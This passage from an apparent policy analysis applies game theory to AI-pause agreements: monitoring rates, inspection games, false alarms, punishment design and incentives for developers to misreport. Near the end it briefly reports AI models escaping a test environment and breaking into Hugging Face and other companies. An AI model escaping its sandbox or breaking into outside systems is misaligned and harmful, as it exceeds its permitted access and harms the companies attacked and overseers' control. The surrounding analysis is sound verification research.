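A penalty from outside could replace the threat to resume. If a finding brought only a fine, the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery would have to exceed the gain of 0.7. At a 32 per cent chance of discovery, the fine would have to be at least 2.2, which is more than the whole benefit of the pause. At a 90 per cent chance, 0.78 would be enough. Better monitoring therefore reduces the penalty an agreement needs, but some penalty is still necessary, and under the voluntary arrangements of 2026 a developer caught in a breach risks little beyond damage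 to its reputation.

### Why the required monitoring grows during a pause

While both parties comply, the gap between their capabilities stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts in month 18 begins with the same model as one that starts on the first day, but has much more computing power to improve it. It reaches the leader's paused frontier sooner, which shortens the window in which the leader can respond. The required monitoring rate is 0.383 divided by this window, so it rises as the window shrinks.

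| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs | Better than an open race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The two limits on m meet at month 18.9 of the planned 36, when the window has shrunk to 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the window can shrink to 3.4 months, and the agreement stays workable until month 31.8. From then on, the pause is scheduled to end before a breach could succeed, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the parties need a window of 13.8 months but have only 12 on the first day, so the agreement can never start.

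Delay in responding has a similar effect, because the time a developer needs to restart its work shortens the window. A one-month delay brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it to month 10.9. The date is also month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

These results count against using the same detection standard throughout an agreement. Suppose the parties promise to discover any breach within a year, which suits the 12-month window at the start. A follower that breaches in month 12 catches up after 8.6 months, so inspectors who discover the breach after ten months meet the standard but are too late to protect the leader's lead. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or restarting earlier. Capping new chips during the pause would address the cause directly but raise the cost of pausing.

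The parties can also make the pause more valuable. Gan considers an agreement under which the follower matches the leader's safety research and inspectors check that it does. He estimates that this would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, that cut raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes a breach less tempting and leaves more to spend on monitoring. The last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to the cost, but the agreement still lasts longer than before if the cost per unit of monitoring is below about 34.

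### Developers only months apart

Gan's follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lag because it has very little computing power of its own and relies on the leader's discoveries. A competitor with its own large data centres would be quicker. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, or 0.087 findings a month. That is above the limit of 0.056, so the two could not start an agreement at the baseline cost, but they could at half that cost.

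For equally equipped developers who do not learn from each other, Gan's formula for the catch-up time at the start of a pause simplifies to

12 × log₂(2 − 2^(−L/12)) months,

where L is the lag in months. A lag of three months gives a window of about 2.6 months. Deterrence then takes 0.15 findings a month, and the parties could afford it only if a unit of monitoring cost 10 or less, compared with Gan's 27. At the baseline cost, an agreement between developers with equal computing power requires a lag of at least 11.6 months. If the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power, 4.9 months is enough.

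By this measure, two developers that are exactly level have no window, because any secret progress immediately puts the breaching party ahead. But a one-week lead would rarely be decisive, so for equally matched developers Gan instead asks how large a lead must be before the other side can no longer recover. He measures this lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the takeoff. If six months of such progress is decisive, the agreement can never start. The agreement holds until month 5.7 if a decisive lead takes nine months, until month 12.4 if it takes twelve, and until month 22.8 if it takes eighteen.

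For companies a few months apart, the size of a decisive lead matters more than who is ahead today. If rivals can match each new model within a few months and customers switch freely, a secret project would have to run for a long time before it did lasting harm. If AI systems have begun to do most of the work of improving themselves, a much shorter lead might be enough to do such harm. An agreement between the same two companies could therefore be workable one year and unworkable the next, even with the same rules and inspectors.

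The last workable date also depends on expectations about who would win an open race. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to cheat. With Gan's original six-month lag, that date then moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader expects 60 per cent.

### What the dates depend on

These dates come from a working paper and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. The price alone determines whether the agreement lasts 31.8 months or never begins, and nobody has measured it. Gan also says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and that he checked all of its output. Readers can check the two limits on m in a few lines, but the response windows come from the simulation.

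The game covers a single review period, so the parties cannot renegotiate, build up trust or punish a breach in later rounds. Gan expects that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier. He assumes that all findings are true and public, which leaves out false alarms. He also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at the end. If it could happen earlier, or if developers cared less about the distant future, a late discovery would hurt the breaching party less. Deterrence would then take more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner if the other inputs stayed the same.

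Gan's definition of a decisive breach is also open to question. In the main example, the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the leader's paused frontier. But in Gan's simulation of a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower advances, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that stage first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The definition fits cases where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it to attack the leader's systems.

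### What an inspector gains by announcing its plans

In Gan's model, the parties fix the monitoring rate before either decides whether to cheat. Research on inspection games shows that this order matters a great deal. In these games, an inspector with limited resources monitors an inspectee who may want to break the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s.

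In the game below, an evaluator decides whether to inspect a developer, and the developer decides whether to breach the agreement. The evaluator's payoffs are listed first and are invented. It loses 1 by inspecting, 10 by missing a breach, and 3 by finding one, which includes the 1 for inspecting. The developer's payoffs come from the running example.

| | Developer complies | Developer breaches |
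|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator inspects** | −1, 2.5 | −3, 1.0 |
| **Evaluator does not inspect** | 0, 2.5 | −10, 3.2 |

In every cell, one of the two would rather have done something else. If the developer complies, the evaluator would rather save the cost of inspecting, and if the evaluator doesn't inspect, the developer would rather breach. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two actions. If the evaluator inspects with probability p, the developer is indifferent when

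1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5, so p = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 0.32.

This is the same 32 per cent as in Gan's calculation, because the developer faces the same gamble. If the developer breaches with probability q, the evaluator is indifferent when

−1 × (1 − q) − 3 × q = −10 × q, so q = 1/8.

The developer breaches one time in eight, and the evaluator's expected payoff is −1.25. Harsher punishment does not change how often the developer breaches, because the breach probability, q, depends only on the evaluator's payoffs. If discovery left the developer with 0 instead of 1.0, the evaluator could inspect less often, with a probability of 0.22, but the developer would still breach one time in eight.

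Now suppose the evaluator first publicly commits to inspecting with a probability just above 0.32, but keeps the dates secret. The developer now does better by complying every time. The evaluator pays only for its inspections, and its expected payoff rises from −1.25 to about −0.32. The developer gets 2.5, as it did on average before. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove more generally that a player who can commit first to a strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game without commitment. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions an inspectee who knows the procedures in advance will comply.

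The announcement works only if the evaluator cannot secretly go back on it. Once the developer complies, every inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the evaluator is tempted to skip some. If the developer expects this, both return to the mixed equilibrium. One safeguard is to choose inspection dates by a random draw that outsiders can check afterwards. In Gan's game, the advance payment serves the same purpose, which is why full compliance is possible there.

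Fixed inspection budgets create a further weakness. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer series of periods, while the inspectee sees and counts them. If a developer plans one breach in a year of monthly periods, and gains 1 if it succeeds but loses 1 if an inspector visits that month, von Stengel's formula gives it an expected gain of 0.85 with one inspection a year, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. If the inspector can publicly commit to a random schedule, the inspectee complies until the last visit, after which it can breach without risk. An evaluator based permanently inside the company avoids this problem, as long as the developer can't tell when the evaluator has stopped looking.

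An inspector can often schedule its visits well without knowing the developer's payoffs. In von Stengel's game, the best schedule doesn't depend on how many breaches the developer plans, what each is worth, or whether an earlier breach went undetected. Akira Okada writes in the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that technical quantities such as detection probabilities are enough to find the schedule that detects a breach soonest, but studying deterrence also requires knowing the parties' preferences. An evaluator's statement that it would find a secret training run within three months is therefore not enough to show that the developer would be deterred.

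### When transparency itself does harm

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main drawback of monitoring is usually what the inspectors learn. An inspection that confirms a military base has no forbidden weapons may also show how best to attack the base. Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If the access needed to deter cheating would already reveal that much, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

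Inspections can create the same difficulty in the running example. Suppose they teach developer B enough about A's methods to raise B's payoffs from a breach and from an open race by 0.4 each, while B's payoff from joint restraint stays at 2.5. Deterring B then takes ln(2.2 / 1.1) / 12, or 0.058 findings a month. This is slightly more than the maximum of 0.056 that either party would accept, so the inspections make the agreement unworkable.

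Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The three conflicts account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they were all between governments, whereas a company that loses a trade secret can go to court.

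AI developers have a great deal to hide, because the engineers, code and records that would show whether a company is secretly training a model would also show how it trains models. Developers withheld full employee-like access from embedded evaluators, partly to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. Inspection must also be more intrusive when a forbidden capability closely resembles a permitted civilian one, and a data centre that serves customers may look much like one that trains a forbidden model.

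Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the parties could always find an agreement, even with imperfect monitoring. Inspections are also safer at sites that hold few other secrets. They compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on building bombs from it, which might require access to many military bases. By the same reasoning, developers could limit and count computing power in large data centres more safely than they could let outsiders read their research. An independent evaluator who tells a rival only whether the developer complied would also reveal much less to the rival than an inspection by the rival's own team.

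Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* questions whether adversaries should start by working out how to prove compliance without helping each other's spies. Both must first be open in principle to a deal, and the article finds that they are not. This order makes sense in Gan's terms, because unless C exceeds R for both parties, there is no gain to offset the burden of any monitoring. Hassabis and Amodei's remarks in Davos suggest that some developers are open to a deal, but they do not speak for every company whose participation an agreement would need.

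In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with an added processor that can produce verifiable claims about how the chip has run and will run. A developer could then prove that it had kept to a limit without showing anyone its code. Rivals would first have to trust the chips, so Aarne and Petrie propose a jointly reviewed design, oversight of the factories and tests on random samples. If inspectors test one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. But a developer may need to alter only one chip to smuggle a finished model out of the system, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of testing that chip.

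## Allowing for late detection, false alarms and distrust

Developers can test the models their rivals have released, but not those their rivals keep internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies were worried about such internal models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarizes her reporting, describes these models as far more capable than the public ones. Neither account quantifies the gap, but if it is large, a developer that judges a rival by its products will learn of a secret breach only when the resulting products are released.

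Gan's calculation allows for late discovery, but it assumes that every finding is true and that each party knows what the other wants. Without these assumptions, an agreement may need more monitoring, and the parties have to decide how much evidence justifies a response.

### How long a developer can race unseen

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a gap between internal and released models. New capability stays inside the firm for a fixed lag L, and it earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only on release. Two firms start level and advance at the speed of safety research, g. If one secretly switches to full speed, which is 1, it gains 1 − g of capability on the other per unit of time. After L, the rival sees the breach and switches to full speed too, so the firm that breached keeps a lead of L(1 − g).

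Their Proposition 4 compares the value of such a breach, B(L), with the value of pacing forever. If the hazard λ is constant above the safety threshold, the formula for the breach simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Here r is the discount rate, α the return on a firm's own capability and β the effect of its rival's. The first term covers the period when the rival still paces, and the second covers the race that follows. In the middle range of risk, where both racing and pacing can be equilibria, pacing holds only if L is no longer than a maximum, L*, at which a breach and pacing are worth the same.

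Fudenberg and Koh do not calculate L* for particular numbers, but their formula makes it easy. With the numbers from their earlier example (an own return of 2, a rival's effect of 1, a discount rate of 3 and a safety speed of one half), pacing is worth 0.4 and the longest tolerable lag in the middle range is

L* = −ln[0.8 × (1 − λ) × (2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

| Hazard | Value of a breach seen at once | Value of a breach never seen | Longest tolerable lag |
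|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

When the danger is greater, an agreement can hold with slower detection, because a firm that races can be harmed by the disaster it risks, while two firms that pace along the safety threshold face no such risk. As the hazard rises, the value of a breach falls while the value of pacing stays the same, so a firm needs a longer secret lead to gain from a breach. At a hazard of 1, a firm gains nothing from a breach even if it is certain that nobody will ever notice.

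These lags are in the model's units of time, which do not convert neatly into months. If a discount rate of 3 per unit stands for 30 per cent a year, one unit is ten years and a lag of 0.20 is two years. But a firm's own progress at full speed would then raise its profits by only about 20 per cent a year, and in a faster-growing industry the same lag would be much shorter in calendar time. It is more useful to compare the rows, which show that the firms can tolerate detection three times as slow at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7.

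Racing together remains an equilibrium however short the lag, because neither of two level firms can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

The model also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody. But Business Today reports that Axios linked unreleased models to major safety incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If a developer uses an internal model to build the next one, its secret lead can grow faster than the formula accounts for. The lag may also vary, because a developer with something to hide can postpone a release.

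Amodei has suggested a law under which developers would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require them to offer the model to the public during the wait. Rivals would then see each model before it could help build its successor, but the public would also get models that some of the developers' own staff consider too unsafe to release. Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag without a release.

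### When nobody wants to stop first

Slow news also discourages a developer that would like to stop. *Racing to Ruin*, the other model by Fudenberg and Koh, shows why. Each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Danger comes only from development, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some point in the race, the hazard rises to match the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier never passes this point in any equilibrium. If one firm stops there, the other does best to stop too, so either firm can end the race.

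In one of their examples, firms share a market according to their relative capability. When two firms are level, a firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. Both firms stop after about 3.5 units of time, when the hazard reaches 0.8. If market shares did not depend on capability, profits would grow at a rate of only 0.3, and both firms would stop after 1.0 unit. Rivalry can therefore lead firms to develop much more capable systems, even when each firm sees everything the other does.

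Suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it does, the firm that stopped stands still while its rival advances, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, an own return of 0.5 and a rival's effect of 0.25. With instant news, both firms stop at once. If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. By the same formula, doubling the hazard raises this limit to 35 units, so here too, greater danger allows slower news before racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

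With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until the news reaches it. Both may therefore continue past the point where they would have stopped under instant news. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot is small when news is fast. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only the progress it can make before it hears the news, while both firms lose at a steady rate for as long as neither stops. Once news is fast enough, halving its average delay roughly halves the upper bound on the expected overshoot.

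These results depend on what stopping achieves. If existing models stayed dangerous forever, a uniformly higher hazard would prolong the race, because firms already likely to be ruined have less to protect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that danger ends once safety research catches up, so pausing is still worthwhile. Real pauses are also reversible, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat to resume can support earlier stops but can also sustain races beyond the original limit.

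### A rival that may never stop

The last part of *Racing to Ruin* adds distrust. Each firm either is rational, with the payoffs above, or never stops, and neither knows which type the other is. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2 units, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give two trust thresholds, 8.7 and 17.4 per cent.

If trust is below 8.7 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops is too likely to face a rival that keeps racing. Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, rational firms may all stop immediately, but they may also race forever because neither will stop first. Above 17.4 per cent, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the rival is likely to keep racing until it hears news. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever, to at most 4.4 per cent when trust is 50 per cent.

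In this example, the thresholds are this low because a joint stop is worth 10 times a firm's current profit, while an endless race is worth only about 1.2 times. A developer that expected less from a joint stop, or more from a race, would need more trust.

Faster detection does not always help. Suppose trust is 8.3 per cent and the firms plan to stop together on an agreed date. A firm could instead keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If the rival never stops, the firm has not fallen behind. If the rival does stop, the firm's delay exposes it to extra risk of disaster, but faster detection reduces that extra risk and so makes delaying more attractive.

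| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 2.0 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The first two payoffs apply if a rational rival stops on the agreed date, and the third applies if it stops only when it learns that the other firm has stopped. At a delay of 2.5, keeping to the date is the better choice. At 2.0, waiting for confirmation is better, so neither firm stops on the date. Stopping first is not yet worthwhile either, so both race until disaster. A firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever only when the average delay falls below about 0.56.

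Even instant news can't fully replace trust. With trust at 8.3 per cent, it lowers the bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever only to about 30 per cent. Below 4.7 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster however fast the news travels. In this model, firms lose nothing by waiting for confirmation. Parties who improve their monitoring a little could change that by also penalizing anyone who hasn't stopped by the agreed date.

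### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm is a finding of breach against a party that complied. Suppose that in the running example, 10 per cent of the periods in which both developers comply end in a false alarm, after which both race. Complying is then worth

0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35

instead of 2.5. A breach still pays 3.2 if it leads to no alarm and 1.0 if it leads to a race. To deter it, the chance of a race after a breach must be at least (3.2 − 2.35) / 2.2, or about 39 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when every finding is true.

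Whether inspectors must find more breaches depends on which developers are falsely accused. If faulty sensors accuse honest and dishonest developers equally often, a developer in breach also has a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken alarm, so a 32 per cent chance of a true finding is still enough to deter it. But false alarms may come mainly from honest records, as when a developer logs an unusual test run and inspectors misread it. A cheater can avoid these alarms by keeping false records that show nothing unusual, so the chance of a true finding must then be the full 39 per cent.

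In both cases the agreement is worth less to the parties, so they will pay for less monitoring. Their gain from joint restraint falls from 1.5 to 1.35, which lowers the most monitoring they will buy from 0.056 to 0.050 findings a month. Adding false alarms to Gan's two limits on monitoring moves the last workable date of the pause from month 18.9 to about month 16 if the false alarms harm everyone, and to about month 8 if they harm only compliant parties.

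The parties could investigate each alarm before acting on it. Suppose this takes a month and reduces mistaken races from 10 per cent of compliant periods to 2 per cent. If only compliant parties suffer false alarms, the last workable date moves later, from about month 8 to month 13. If all parties suffer them, compliant or not, the date moves earlier, from about month 16 to month 14, because the lost month of response time outweighs the benefit of fewer mistakes. An evaluator should therefore find out how false alarms arise as well as how often they occur.

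### How much evidence should trigger a response

Cartels have the same problem. Their members agree to limit output to keep prices high, but each can secretly sell more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls when a member sells more than agreed, but also when demand is weak. The members therefore set a trigger price in advance. If the price falls below it, every member returns to competitive output for a set number of periods, then limits output again.

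In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the members know this. They still have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would go unpunished if they excused every low price. Similarly, if an agreement deterred AI developers completely, all its alarms would be false, but the parties would still have to respond to them.

A higher trigger makes such mistakes rarer but lets more breaches go undetected. Suppose inspectors estimate how much of a developer's computing power they cannot account for. For compliant developers, the estimate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a breach raises the mean to 2. If the parties respond to any estimate above 1.28, they catch 76 per cent of breaches but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of compliant periods. If they raise the trigger to 2.33, false alarms fall to 1 per cent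 of compliant periods, but they catch only 37 per cent of breaches.

The higher trigger is better in the running example, since it still deters a breach and makes complying worth 2.485 instead of 2.35. But if the parties have misjudged a developer's payoffs and it breaches anyway, the breach goes undetected 63 per cent of the time.

### Permanent and graduated punishment

To see how long a punishment should last, suppose the developers earn the running example's payoffs every period and weight each period at 90 per cent of the one before. Suppose also that 10 per cent of compliant periods end in a false alarm, and that after any alarm, true or false, both developers race for a fixed number of periods before returning to joint restraint.

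| Length of the race after an alarm | Chance of an alarm needed to deter a breach | Average payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 67% | 2.38 |
| 2 periods | 42% | 2.28 |
| 5 periods | 27% | 2.10 |
| 10 periods | 23% | 1.95 |
| Permanent | 20% | 1.79 |

A permanent race can deter breaches with weaker monitoring than a shorter race would need, but it does the most harm to honest developers. The first false alarm comes after ten periods on average and ends the agreement for good. If inspectors can raise an alarm after half of all breaches, a race of two periods is enough to deter them, and a longer one only increases the harm from false alarms.

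People may keep punishing for longer than theory predicts. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of two theories of collusion, including Green and Porter's, found that monitoring was key to helping participants collude, but that permanent price wars described their behaviour better than temporary ones. Parties who want a punishment to end should therefore write its end date into the agreement, before any dispute arises.

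Even a short race as punishment can be very dangerous, because the capability gained remains afterwards. Cartels do not face this difficulty, since prices can recover after a price war. In the model from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, suppose safety has a speed of one half, and both firms race for 0.2 units of time from the safety threshold and then pause until safety catches up. The pause takes another 0.2 units, so the frontier is above the threshold for 0.4 units in all. At a hazard of 0.7, the chance of disaster over that time is 24 per cent.

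A permanent race at that hazard eventually makes disaster certain. Yet the firms' payoffs fall by only about 7 per cent, from 0.40 to 0.37, because Fudenberg and Koh count the firms' lost profits but not harm to anyone else. This punishment could therefore be catastrophic for the public even if the two companies regard it as a modest loss.

Their pacing equilibrium includes a milder response: if the frontier is not too far above the safety threshold, the leader can wait for its rival. The rival adds no danger by catching up. Suppose a breach has put one firm 0.1 ahead of both its rival and the safety threshold. If that firm pauses, its rival catches up after 0.1 units of time and the safety threshold catches up after 0.2. By then the firm no longer has a lead, and the two have avoided a new race.

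The milder response also has a drawback. A firm that breaches risks losing only its lead and keeps whatever it earned before discovery, so with a detection lag the response may not deter it. Proposition 4's limits already assume a permanent race after discovery, and no equilibrium in the middle range can sustain pacing beyond them. Under a milder response, pacing can therefore withstand at most the same lag, and may require a shorter one.

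A graduated agreement could combine these responses. A weak alarm would lead to extra inspections, which don't increase either side's AI capabilities. After a confirmed breach, the offender would have to pause while its rival caught up, and perhaps pay a fine to remove any profit. The parties would fully resume development only if an offender refused to pause, or if a breach could become decisive before the milder steps took effect.

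The steps also have to fit within the response window. At the start of Gan's pause, the window is 12 months, and three steps of two months each would use half of it. By month 24 the window is only 5.7 months, so a follower that broke the agreement could overtake the leader before the third step was complete, even if inspectors discovered the breach on its first day.

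## Checking whether developers gain by misreporting

Each of those steps starts with a report, and the developer is often the first to know what went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other companies months earlier. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This claim fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity itself.

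To test whether an agreement rewards honesty, an analyst works out what a developer gets for each answer it could give to a regulator, an auditor or a verifier the parties have agreed on. (Reports to a rival raise a further problem, because the rival can use them to compete.)

### Which lie pays

Whether a developer gains by misreporting depends on what an honest report triggers. In the running example, suppose both developers are racing and one finds that its model has crossed a danger threshold. If the rules require it to pause alone, it gets 0.6 by reporting honestly and 1.0 by staying silent and remaining in an open race. If the rules require both developers to pause, it gets 2.5 by reporting honestly.

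| Report | What it may trigger | Lie that usually pays | When the opposite lie pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability against a threshold | A pause or costly safeguards | Understating it | Rivals must pause too, and the reporter is behind |
| Safety work | Permission to continue or resume | Overstating it | Developers must share their results with rivals |
| Computing power | A cap, or stricter duties for larger developers | Understating it | Future caps depend on past use |
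| Incidents | An investigation, a suspension or bad publicity | Omitting, playing down or delaying them | Regulators treat many reports as a sign of diligence |

A threshold can reward developers for understating their spending, as in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer would have to retain an outside verifier if it had gross revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over 36 months. A company that had spent $10.1 billion could escape this duty by recording $200 million of it as something other than AI development. Moving the spending to an affiliate wouldn't work, because the bill counts affiliates too.

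Developers can also exploit the way a figure is calculated. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how much of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research. The figure would be an average over the month before publication. A developer that knows the publication date could postpone some of that work until the month is over. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the month at random afterwards.

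Charnock and colleagues also recognize that developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A report that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research could reveal its strategy and push rivals to speed up. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. Honest reports would then reveal less to rivals, so a developer would have less to gain by lying.

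### Rules that make the truth the best answer

Suppose a new model carries either a low risk or a high risk, and only its developer knows which. If the developer releases it immediately, the chance of a serious incident within a year is 2 per cent for a low-risk model and 40 per cent for a high-risk one. The regulator wants developers of high-risk models to spend three months adding safeguards, which costs them $200 million in lost sales. If the regulator simply asks developers which risk their model carries, every developer will answer "low risk".

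The regulator can instead attach a bond to that answer. A developer that reports low risk may release its model immediately, but it forfeits $1 billion if a serious incident follows within a year. A developer that reports high risk waits three months and posts no bond. The expected costs are:

| | Reports low risk | Reports high risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is low-risk** | 2% × $1 billion = $20 million | $200 million |
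| **Model is high-risk** | 40% × $1 billion = $400 million | $200 million |

Telling the truth now costs developers less in both rows, so the rules are incentive-compatible. Any bond between $500 million and $10 billion works. Developers of high-risk models would lie if the bond were smaller, and even developers of low-risk models would prefer to wait if it were larger.

Real procedures involve hearings, appeals and deadlines. The revelation principle, which Roger Myerson and other economists developed in the 1970s, shows that an analyst can still study them as if they asked each party a single question. If a set of rules produces an outcome in equilibrium, another set can produce the same outcome by asking each party what it knows, and each party does best by answering truthfully.

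This is true because an official could ask each developer about its model and then go through the complicated procedure on its behalf, making the moves that a developer with such a model would have chosen. If a developer with a high-risk model claimed it was low-risk, the official would make the moves that suit a low-risk model. The developer could have made those moves itself under the original procedure, but it did better with others, so it has no reason to lie to the official.

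The principle is most useful for showing what no procedure can achieve. If the regulator can impose only delays, and a month's delay harms every developer equally, no procedure can make high-risk models wait longer than low-risk ones, because every developer would give whichever answer led to the shorter delay. The regulator needs something that penalizes a liar more than an honest developer, such as a bond, a fine or an audit.

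The official also has to use the answers only as announced. If developers expect an admission of high risk to bring stricter rules the following year, honesty costs them more than the $200 million delay. Developers of high-risk models gain by lying if they expect those rules to cost them more than another $200 million. Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

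### How often an auditor has to check

A bond deters lies only if incidents come to light and the developer can pay. An auditor can instead check the report itself, but that costs money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend studied this problem for loans. The borrower knows how well its project did, but the lender can find out only by paying for a check. If checks are predictable, then under the best contract the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender checks only when the borrower claims it can't pay in full. Checking claims of success would waste money, because no borrower gains by making them falsely.

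By the same logic, auditors of AI developers should concentrate on the reports that spare a developer some burden. But these are also the most common reports. Few borrowers default, whereas most developers will report most of the time that their models are below the threshold, so auditing every such report would be expensive. Townsend noted that random checks can be cheaper, but auditors would still have to decide how many are enough.

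Let G be what a developer gains by successfully concealing something, F the penalty if it is caught, and p the effective audit probability, meaning the chance that an audit takes place and finds the lie. A developer that lies keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p. Telling the truth is at least as good when

(1 − p) × G ≤ p × F, or p ≥ G / (G + F).

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. One of the grounds is giving it misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the ceiling is $0.6 billion. If concealment is worth $1 billion, the chance of catching it must be at least 1 / 1.6, or 62.5 per cent, even if the Commission always imposes the maximum fine. Other penalties give very different results:

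| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $1 billion lie |
|---|---|---|
| California's law, one violation | $1 million | 99.9% |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | 92% |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 73% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 62.5% |
| A ceiling of 10% of turnover, as in EU competition law | $2 billion | 33% |

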